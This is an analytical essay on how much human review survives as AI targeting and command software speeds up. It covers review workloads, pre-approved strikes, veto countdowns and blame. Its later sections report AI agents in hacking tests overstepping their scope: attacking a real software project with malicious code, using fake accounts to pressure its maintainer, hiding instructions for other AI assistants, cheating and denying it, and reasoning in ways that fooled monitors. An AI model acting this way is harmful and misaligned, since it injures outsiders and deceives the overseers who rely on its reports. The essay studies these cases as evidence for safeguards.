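Suppose software recommends strikes on vehicles along a front, and three officers share the work of reviewing them. Each review takes ten minutes, enough to watch the video, check a second source and telephone someone, so together the officers can review 18 recommendations an hour. Then an upgrade raises the number of recommendations to 180 an hour. To review them all, the officers can spend only one minute on each.

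The commander has four choices:

- Let a queue form. It grows by 162 cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 1,296 cases are waiting, and the officers would need another 72 hours to clear them, by which time most of the vehicles will have moved.
- Add staff. Ten minutes per case requires 30 officers on duty at once, or 90 to cover three shifts a day.
- Take fewer cases. The officers review only the 18 most important, but if the software picks those 18, it has in effect rejected the other 162 by itself.
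- Accept a weaker review.

A weaker review is the easiest choice to drift into, because it needs no new staff and nobody has to order it, but it can lead to many more wrong strikes. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and the officers catch 80% of the errors with ten minutes per case but only 40% with one minute. If they review ten times as many cases in the same time, wrong strikes rise about 30-fold, from roughly 0.2 an hour to 5.4.

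The officers could instead divide their time unevenly. If they spend ten minutes on each of the 12 most worrying cases, they have 21 seconds for each of the other 168. Reviewers reportedly spent about that long on each name from Lavender, but here the short reviews result from a sensible attempt to set priorities.

### Five stages from recommending to acting

The same three officers could work in any of these ways:

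| Stage | What the officers do at 180 cases an hour | What the commander gains | What the commander gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review | Study 18 cases for ten minutes each | An informed decision on each strike | The 162 cases that wait or lapse |
| Batch approval | Approve nine lists of 20, at about a minute per case | No queue | Close attention to any one vehicle |
| Approval by category in advance | Review only the cases that a standing rule doesn't cover | Ten minutes for each unusual case, if the rule covers 90% | Any look at the cases the rule covers |
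| Action unless vetoed | Watch a new countdown start every 20 seconds | Strikes that go ahead even when officers are busy | The safe result when nobody responds |
| Monitoring only | Watch totals and a map, and halt the system if something looks wrong | A pace that no longer depends on staff | Any decision about a single vehicle |

With batch approval, the software still only recommends targets, and an officer can cross out any of them. But the officer may miss a mistake, because a water tanker wrongly listed as launcher 14 of 20 looks much like the 13 launchers above it on the list.

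The software becomes an acting system when the commander approves a category of targets in advance, such as launchers in one valley, at least 500 metres from any house, that the software identifies with more than 95% confidence. The change may feel small if officers approved 990 of the last 1,000 such cases, because their review then looks like a waste of time. But at 162 cases an hour, a rule that also approves the 1% they used to reject adds one or two strikes an hour.

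A veto system lets strikes go ahead when officers can't review them. If an enemy jams the link to the officers, the system carries out every strike, whereas individual review would stop them all. With a 60-second countdown, each of the three officers receives a new case every minute, so if an officer vetoes one strike and spends ten minutes checking it, about ten others go ahead unreviewed.

Someone who only monitors the system can see errors in the totals but rarely in a single case. They might notice, for example, that the software has reported more destroyed launchers than the enemy owned.

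Returning to ten-minute reviews is harder than giving them up. A headquarters that relies on vetoes, with three officers and plans for 180 strikes an hour, would have to find 27 more officers or give up 90% of its strikes, perhaps during a battle. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns of this kind of drift, in which armed forces get used to limited human judgment and the standard of civilian protection falls.

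Some researchers want commanders to move between the stages deliberately. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes keeping a person in the loop for decisions that could escalate a conflict and on the loop when the pace is high. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, a related paper from INSS at the US National Defense University, would give software more freedom to gather and sort intelligence but require immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. This seems safer under pressure, because a busy headquarters can always cite a high pace to justify loosening control but can't easily pass off a strike as intelligence work. Either plan works only if the force keeps enough trained reviewers for the decisions that need human approval.

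### When review becomes the slowest step

Faster software makes human review look slower, even when the review takes as long as it did before. Suppose a staff needs six hours to prepare a strike option and ten minutes to review it. The review takes less than 3% of the total time, so nobody would try to shorten it. If software prepares the same option in five seconds, the ten-minute review makes up 99% of the total time.

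US officials promise that AI will speed up the work that comes before a decision. The Pentagon says Agent Network will present options "within seconds" but will not select or strike targets by itself. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, saying that AI tools can turn work that took hours or even days "into seconds". Neither statement specifies how long the decision itself should take. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions, even with tight safeguards.

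Pressure for speed can also spread to the steps after a strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units with faster targeting will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too, and they propose AI support for that as well. Their definition of a decision support system already includes automating many of the steps that carry out a decision, such as sending target assignments to units. This automation is harmless if a person has made the decision properly, but it removes pauses in which someone might have reconsidered.

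*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. This claim is the best-known evidence that AI can replace staff. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

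Probasco doesn't report how the corps measured performance, how long people spent on each target or how many targets they got wrong. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, with real civilians near its targets and an enemy trying to hide those targets. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but weak evidence that 20 people can judge targets in combat as well as 2,000 did.

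Much of the saving probably came from reducing clerical work. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer in 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. A team of 20 doing only analysis would have a third as much time for it. This is a rough check, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell, but it suggests that better data handling alone may not explain the whole reduction.

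Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go further, with firing units using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a 20-person cell had to make them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Some dismissals could be much quicker, for example when the software has marked a haystack. But if each decision took ten minutes, making 1,000 in an hour would require 167 reviewers.

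Language models have since raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). That is about 208 an hour, slightly more than in the example with three officers. Spending ten minutes reviewing each target would take 35 people on duty around the clock. Since 5,000 is a capacity and not the number of targets US forces strike, it indicates how much pressure the software could put on reviewers, but we can't infer from it how hastily they work now.

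### "AI initiates actions"

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of "Joint Targeting", its doctrine for choosing and striking targets, but has not published the text. Bloomberg, which saw internal documents, reported in June that the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as an evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language account of Bloomberg's report, a person starts every action under the current rules, whereas AI could start some steps in the systems the doctrine envisages.

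The word "actions" could mean sending a drone to look at a vehicle, adding the vehicle to a target list or firing a missile at it. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, concludes that the doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That conclusion is stronger than the quoted words support, since they don't mention firing and seem to describe a possible future. Wondrasek also quotes the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

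Even so, "human monitoring" would normally mean that a person is on the loop. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether that person would see each action in time to veto it or would only watch the overall result.

Public statements by US leaders sound quite different. Cooper posted that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that humans are kept in the loop when AI is involved in military decisions (Finley, Groves and Kinnard, 2026, *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget*). President Trump told Time magazine that AI would not make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. After the doctrine became known, a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously.

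The statements and the doctrine can all be true on paper, for several reasons:

- Hegseth and the official described current practice, while the doctrine looks ahead.
- Cooper and Trump were talking about lethal decisions. AI could start every earlier step, from moving sensors to ranking targets, and leave only the shot to a person.
- A person can be in the loop for 20 seconds or for ten minutes. Hegseth's assurance would cover both.
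- A commander who approves a category in advance can claim to have made the final decision about every target in it.

That last claim doesn't fit Cooper's statement well, because the software then decides when to shoot and which vehicles belong in the category. If US forces approve strikes on the ground that way, Cooper's promise will need rewording. The promise is more specific than the others, so it is more useful to anyone who wants to hold the military to it.

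Experts warned Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Signs that review has become nominal

Review is nominal when a person still approves each action but has almost no effect on what happens. A force can look for this in its own records. Each of the usual signs also has an innocent explanation, so none of them is proof:

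| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approve nearly everything | The software is very accurate | Whether they catch errors that testers have planted |
| Review time keeps falling | Officers have learned the job, or the display has improved | Whether difficult cases still take longer than easy ones |
| Nobody records reasons | The form doesn't ask for any | Whether officers can explain a particular approval the next day |
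| Nobody uses the veto | There was nothing to stop | How many vetoes the known error rate should produce |

The last check is to compare how often officers use the veto with how often they should. At 180 actions an hour, a system takes 4,320 actions a day. If 5% are wrong and officers notice only one error in ten, they should still use the veto about 22 times a day. A week without a veto means that the system is far more accurate than that, that the officers notice almost nothing, that they are reluctant to press the button, or that the button doesn't work. Someone should test the button to rule out the last explanation.

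Review time is most informative when compared with workload. If officers take ten minutes per case on a quiet day and one minute on a busy day, the number of cases determines how long they look, whatever the cases contain. The evidence also sets a minimum review time, since an officer who approves a strike after 15 seconds can't have watched all of a 40-second video.

Wondrasek describes safeguards proposed by Eli Talbert, who would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, have one person find the target and another authorise the strike, and require a one-sentence reason for each decision. These written reasons are useful only if they differ from case to case. If 900 of 1,000 reasons read "valid military target", the force learns almost nothing from the record, even though it is complete.

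An article in The Cove proposes a spoken check instead. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike. For strikes that could harm more civilians, a second officer would also have to agree. Spoken checks are quick, and a commander who hears "source: partner database, last updated 2013" may stop to ask about it. But people can recite a checklist without thinking. The article acknowledges this and argues that an army must ask whether its operators were still thinking clearly, as well as whether they followed the procedure.

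### Does an enemy's speed force the change?

The main argument for giving up review is that the enemy won't wait. US officers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. ABC 17 News notes that the side that completes the loop fastest has an advantage. Alex Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, has written that AI agents could take a force from first strike to victory before a less advanced opponent understands what is happening. Scale AI sells this technology to the Pentagon, so Wang has a financial interest in the claim.

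There is little public evidence about what rivals are doing. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Ross Coffman, a retired US general, says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example is a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. It could be dangerous to anyone who walks past, but it works more like a land mine than like a system that helps a headquarters decide faster. A force could defend against it without giving up its own review of targets.

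Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) says that the speed of future war and rivals' success with AI may require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. The sentence reads like a quotation from the new US doctrine, but Sputnik doesn't mark it as one, and as a Russian state outlet it has reasons to present American plans as alarming.

Even against a faster rival, the time spent on review matters only when it decides whether an operation succeeds. Suppose an enemy launcher fires and then leaves after 12 minutes. With ten minutes of review and a six-minute missile flight, the strike arrives four minutes late. Without review, it arrives in time. The argument for speed is strong here, but the force could keep the review and still hit the launcher. It could move its missiles closer to cut the flight to two minutes, have a drone follow the launcher, or have the evidence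 ready so that review takes only five minutes. If the target is a bridge, ten minutes of review won't make the strike miss, because the bridge can't move.

If both sides cut ten minutes of review, neither gains a lead and both make more mistakes. They might be better off if both kept their reviewers, but each would have to trust the other to do so, because satellites can count missiles but can't show whether an officer read a file before pressing a button. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* notes that the United States and China have little trust and no binding agreement on military AI. It still argues that such warfare is not inevitable but a choice that law and policy can shape. That is right about most decisions in a headquarters, though a commander who expects the enemy to move first has less freedom to choose.

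American institutions are preparing for more autonomy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. In June, a Senate committee approved rules that emphasise human judgment but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Commanders may therefore find it harder to get more reviewers than to get more software.

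### Using speed to buy time

A faster system can also give people more time to think. By Cukor's estimate, 97% of an analyst's time once went to collecting data, which left 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour day. If software cuts that share to 50%, the analyst has five hours for analysis. The commander can use those hours to study the same targets more carefully or to process about 17 times as many with the same care.

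More analysis can also protect civilians. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some unused information may show that a target is a school.

Commanders largely choose the tempo of planned attacks. At the Iran war's average of about 14 targets an hour, three officers on duty could have reviewed each target for ten minutes. Even the first day's rate would have required only seven officers. More would be needed in practice, because reviewers must also examine targets they reject and complicated sites take longer than ten minutes, but the staff would still be small compared with the size of the force.

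The rate also seems to have fallen quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose that US forces struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If those were the first 96 hours of the war, the pace dropped by about two-thirds after the first day. If US forces could slow down that much so soon, they could probably have spread some of the first day's strikes over a longer period, although surprise would have been harder to keep.

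Some defences, such as Patriot in its automatic mode, can't wait for an officer's approval. The risk is that an exception made for incoming missiles gradually grows. A headquarters might extend it to the launchers that fire the missiles, then to trucks that may be carrying more of them, and then to the depot where the trucks are parked. Each extension resembles the one before, but a ten-minute delay that would let a missile hit the base makes little difference when the target is a depot that will still be there tomorrow.

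## Whether the power to act adds risk or moves it

When a headquarters lets software strike depots as well as incoming missiles, it may change the software, the targets and the pace together. If mistakes then become more common, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the permission itself. A fair test would keep the same model, task and data, and change only whether the system may carry out its own output. With the agent that tracks vehicles, an engineer could randomly send half of its flight requests to an officer's queue and the other half straight to the launch system.

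### Four parts of the difference

Suppose the agent requests 1,000 drone flights in a week, 50 of them by mistake. If officers must approve each flight, they stop 30 of the mistakes. They also reject 38 good requests, and another 57 vehicles drive away while good requests wait in the queue. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

| What changes when the agent can launch the drones itself | Effect over the week |
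|---|---|
| Nobody checks a request before launch | 30 more mistaken flights |
| The agent gets more done before staff can halt it during a fault | 20 more mistaken flights |
| The agent does things it didn't do as an adviser, such as taking another unit's drone | 10 more mistaken flights |
| Officers no longer reject or delay good requests | 95 fewer missed vehicles |

Letting the agent act therefore leads to 60 more mistaken flights and 95 fewer missed vehicles. This does less harm unless a mistaken flight is more than about 1.6 times (95 divided by 60) as harmful as a missed vehicle. Many commanders would accept that trade-off for a drone that carries only a camera, but few would if it carried a warhead.

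The catch rate determines the first effect, and the action rate and stopping time determine the second. People who think the risk mostly moves believe that officers stop very few of the important mistakes, because the software makes them before an officer looks. Those who think the power to act adds risk point to speed and to behavior that appears only once a system can act.

### Davidovic's case that the risk moves

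Davidovic argues that an agent built on a large language model takes over the judgments that matter most before a commander sees a target. The argument rests on four features, which are also what makes such agents useful:

- **Initiative.** The agent decides what data to collect next and when to consult a person. Even if programmers write a rule about when it must ask, the language model has to interpret the rule.
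- **Interpretation.** The agent reconciles reports that disagree, such as a video of four vehicles and a patrol's mention of "a small convoy". It may treat the disagreement as a clue or ignore it, and an officer can't easily find out why.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** Given the order to maintain air superiority over a sector, the agent divides it into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. The commander's intention can change along the way.
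- **Dynamic memory.** The agent may raise its estimate of a threat because the new radar data resemble what it stored before an earlier ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can therefore lead to different results, and the officer can't tell whether the agent knows more or has made a mistake.

Davidovic holds that, at a minimum, human judgment should be part of the explanation for what happened. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person, but the best explanation for the mistake is the officer's omission. Davidovic thinks a commander who chooses among targets selected by an agent is in the prosecutor's position.

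One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people already exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that this judgment is too remote if neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain a particular strike. That seems right about a single strike, but a commander who has seen an agent's test results and accepted its error rate has made a real judgment about its strikes in general.

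Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic answers that agents process far too much information for this, so a supervisor would need another AI tool, which would make its own interpretations. This reply is strong if supervising means following every step, but weaker if it means watching the results, because an officer can see that a drone has left a town without understanding the model's reasoning.

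The objection most relevant to the difference between recommending and acting is that a person still makes the final decision when AI only recommends. Davidovic answers by comparing that person to a prosecutor who decides based on evidence the police have selected. But a real prosecutor can ask the police for more evidence, and a defence lawyer can show the video at trial. If the police officer could send the suspect straight to prison, the suspect would lose those chances. The analogy shows that a decision based on selected evidence is a poor safeguard, but it also shows why people would rather keep the later steps.

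### Equal risk or weak approval

Davidovic concludes that using these agents to combine battlefield data for lethal decisions is not justifiable in the foreseeable future. This conclusion covers agents that only advise, and Davidovic doesn't claim that an agent with permission to fire would be equally safe.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 mistaken strikes to an officer, who must approve each one. In 90 of them, the agent left out the evidence that would have revealed the mistake. The officer catches eight of the other ten. Approval stops only 8% of the mistakes, far less than most people would expect from the phrase "a human makes the final decision". Removing the approval step would still allow eight more mistaken strikes, and possibly many more if the agent also worked faster.

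A stronger version of the view that approval is nearly worthless holds that the false sense of safety it creates can do more harm than the approval prevents. Davidovic calls approval "window-dressing" in these cases and warns that it distracts from better safeguards. Suppose a force skips a round of testing that would have halved the agent's mistakes, because an officer has to approve each strike anyway. The force makes 92 mistaken strikes, when it would have made 50 with testing and no approval. But these two cases differ in testing as well as in whether the agent may act without approval. A force that kept both testing and approval would make 46 mistaken strikes.

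Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic because armed forces and their suppliers are already building them. Davidovic's proposed alternatives include new ways of testing people and agents together, and limits that are not left to a language model to interpret. Such fixed limits can work whether the agent advises or acts. For example, a block on targeting buildings without a recent picture would hold even if the agent's reasons for an exception sounded good.

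### Decision support without rules of its own

US weapons policy distinguishes sharply between advising and acting. In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks a commander's options. They attribute this omission to a "flawed presumption" that such software leaves human judgment intact because it doesn't carry out the attack.

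The memo lists ways in which an adviser could go wrong without firing anything:

- An enemy could tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests and recommends attacking allied forces when it meets a particular trigger.
- Training could reward the model for targets that are easy to confirm, so that it ranks them above more important ones.
- The model could tell officers what they want to hear, for example by playing down the likely harm to civilians.
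- The model could recommend moves that make tactical sense but escalate a crisis.

Researchers have seen these failures in experiments with advanced models. The memo doesn't estimate how often they occur in military systems, so the size of the risk can't be determined from it. But it shows that calling a system "decision support" is a poor reason to exempt it from testing. An underestimate of civilian harm is especially hard to catch during approval, because the officer may use that same estimate to decide how carefully to check.

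The memo is weaker evidence that advising and acting are equally risky. An acting system could also fail in all of these ways, and no one would have a last chance to notice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review each target at every stage, which suggests they think review makes a difference.

### An agent attacks a real project

The best public evidence that acting adds risk comes from a July 2026 test by AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. AISI challenged several models to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead targeted a real software project on the public internet. It submitted malicious code to the project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Semafor reports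 that the model also told people it had made an innocent mistake.

The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a testing system through the anonymity network Tor. It then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

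The test conditions made such conduct more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and that Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%). According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution. On a personal blog, the programmer Simon Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

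The 21% is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see. It is more relevant to a military hacking unit, which would also work without those safeguards and sometimes give the model an impossible task.

If Mythos 5 had only been able to recommend steps, it might still have recommended attacking the maintainer. But an operator would have had to create the fake accounts, and posing as a second person to pressure a stranger is unusually easy to recognise as wrong. A reviewer who would miss a water tanker on a list of launchers might well have stopped this. The agent would also have had no reason to pressure anyone until somebody submitted the code, so refusing to submit it could have prevented several later steps.

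An agent that acts also faces reactions that an adviser doesn't, and some of the worst conduct comes in response to them. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

### What the model said and what it did

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it didn't understand that the maintainer was real. The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

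An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" in its summary and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

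With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Both counts include runs in which it prepared an attack but didn't attempt one.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers also use these assistants. Another was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning"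 and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, although they had little information about the training.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but at most slight for Mythos 5.1 and the two GPT models.

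These results are a strong reason not to vet an agent by interviewing it. A commander might ask a model whether it would ever enter a hospital's network, get a thoughtful refusal, and still learn very little about what it will do ten hours into a difficult operation.

The results are less conclusive about the power to act itself, because the researchers compared acting with answering questions, not with recommending. A question about harm prompts the model to consider harm. An officer using decision support would more often ask what to do next, and Mythos 5 might have recommended the attack without mentioning that people could get hurt. Researchers could easily test this by giving the model the same summary, telling it that a person will approve each command before it runs, and checking whether it proposes the same commands that it carries out alone.

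### How common the conduct is

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a wider test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave the model an authorised target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
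|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored 0%, but Opus 5.5's score is more reassuring because it mostly held back when it judged an attack to be wrong or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't see how to succeed. In other runs, the obstacles were as simple as a CAPTCHA that blocked account creation. A military unit that gave GPT-5.5 ready-made accounts and better tools would remove those obstacles, and its score might rise above 0%.

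The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. They may behave better in general, or only when they think they are being watched. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fake.

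### Anthropic's account

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious of these cases, Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository from which most Python packages are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic described the incidents then known as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they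 had pursued the task recklessly.

One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to the fair test. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs that the model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the task history. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from real systems. The model and the data were the same, so the difference seems to come from being in the middle of the task. But being in the middle of a task isn't the same as having permission to act, since an adviser that has spent hours on a plan might develop the same bias.

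The models didn't all fail in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. Clear orders may therefore help much more with one model than with another.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on. A military cyber unit would meet neither condition. Anthropic also gives a reason for caution about low scores, which is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harmful things about 30% of the time in its own simulations of the incidents, compared with 1% or less for delivering malicious code in AISI's scenarios. The two tests counted different acts, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only one would get a very different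 impression depending on which it was.

Part of this evidence supports Davidovic. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, and they would have missed Mythos 5's attack because they judged from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. An officer who reads an agent's explanation before approving a step could make the same mistake. Monitors that checked the model's actions as they happened and could block them caught such behaviour reliably.

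### Other gaps between words and conduct

AI models' conduct can differ from their words outside hacking incidents too. Anthropic reported that in a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, which it had earlier called unethical. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that AISI had caught all five leading models it examined cheating in hacking exercises. Most did not admit it when questioned.

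A false denial and a sincere answer that doesn't predict conduct are different problems, but both make a model's own account less useful to a reviewer. The remedy for both is to compare that account with a log that the model can't edit.

These cases suggest that letting a model act reveals faults that asking it questions does not, but a model that only advises may have the same faults. A model that cheats on a task and hides it could also hide a shortcut in a staff paper, for example by reporting that it had checked 40 sources when it had opened six.

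### Whether agents could make fewer mistakes than people

The best argument on the other side is that an agent can apply the same rule every time, while people get tired, skip steps and decide similar cases differently. Suppose a force requires a picture of a building from the past month before striking it, and busy staff skip that check for one building in ten. If 20 of 1,000 buildings have changed use, staff will miss about two of them, and one could be a school. Software can run the check on all 1,000.

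But software can run the check without permission to strike. A system that only recommends could mark the outdated pictures, and one that can only block a strike could do so until there are new ones. So most of the benefit of consistency doesn't require letting a system attack anything. Permission to act removes only the errors and delays that come from the approval step, such as when an officer wrongly rejects a strike or a launcher escapes while the request waits.

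Language models may also be less consistent than the argument assumes. Given the same 16 clarifications and the same written instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 runs and continued in three. Memory can add variation, since agents with different stored notes may handle the same case differently. An older program with fixed rules would be more predictable, but it would apply a bad rule to every case.

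Annett and Giordano argue that users question a system less once it has proved fast and consistent. A force may therefore lose some of what it gains from a more consistent AI adviser.

The argument is most convincing for sensors. Davidovic opposes using these agents in lethal work but thinks they are probably better and much faster than people at deciding which sensor to use, because they can take in far more data. This is a judgment about the technology, not a measured result. Still, if a wrong choice wastes only a few minutes of a camera's time, a force could let an agent make such choices for a month, compare the results with those of a human staff, and stop if the agent does worse.

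### Who answers for a mistake

Blame often moves, whether or not risk does. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which Davidovic cites, describes operators who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

A system that only recommends can easily put someone in that position. Suppose an officer has one minute to approve each strike and a single database to check it against. The database lists a clinic as a depot, the officer approves the strike, and patients die. An inquiry will find only the officer's name on the approval, because the people who set the pace, bought the software or let the database go out of date signed nothing that day. If reviewers in that job could catch only 8% of such mistakes, the officer would be punished mostly for bad luck.

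If the system attacks without an officer's approval, investigators have to ask who gave it permission to do so and on what evidence. This may lead them to the people who had the most influence, or it may lead nowhere. Annett and Giordano expect that as a system becomes more autonomous, human authority will move towards those who design, program and authorise it, and will spread over so many people that nobody can say clearly who caused an outcome.

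The July incident is a small example. AISI turned on internet access and set a task with no apparent solution, Anthropic trained a model that was willing to deceive a stranger, and nobody approved the attack on the maintainer. Both organisations have taken some responsibility, AISI by accepting that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree" and Anthropic by criticising its own model's conduct. An army whose agent damaged a foreign company's network during a secret operation would have much less reason to be so open.

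Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates the target or recommends lethal force. This would prevent cases where nobody is accountable. But unless that person has time to examine the target, a source of information that doesn't depend on the software, and the authority to refuse without harming their career, they could become the kind of operator Elish describes, held responsible for something they could have done little to prevent.

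The rules for blame also affect how reviewers behave. Officers who expect punishment for a wrong approval but not for a wrong rejection will reject more good requests. If their superiors complain only about delays, they will approve more bad ones. To keep blame from distorting the catch rate, a force has to treat both kinds of error as part of the job and record them in the same way.

Davidovic points out that supervising agents is a different job from judging targets. The supervisor learns to judge whether the agents are working properly, not whether a particular building is a lawful target. It is fair to expect an officer who watches 20 agents to halt one that keeps sending drones to the wrong valley, but much less fair to blame that officer for a label that one of the agents put on a warehouse during the previous shift.

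## Deciding how much authority to give a system

Before an officer can fairly answer for 20 agents, somebody has to decide what each agent may do alone. It is tempting to make that decision once for a whole system, for example by calling it "supervised". This works badly for a command assistant, because the same software may search a database and propose an air strike. It is safer to choose one of four authority levels for each action:

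- **Draft:** the system prepares something but has no connection that would let it carry it out.
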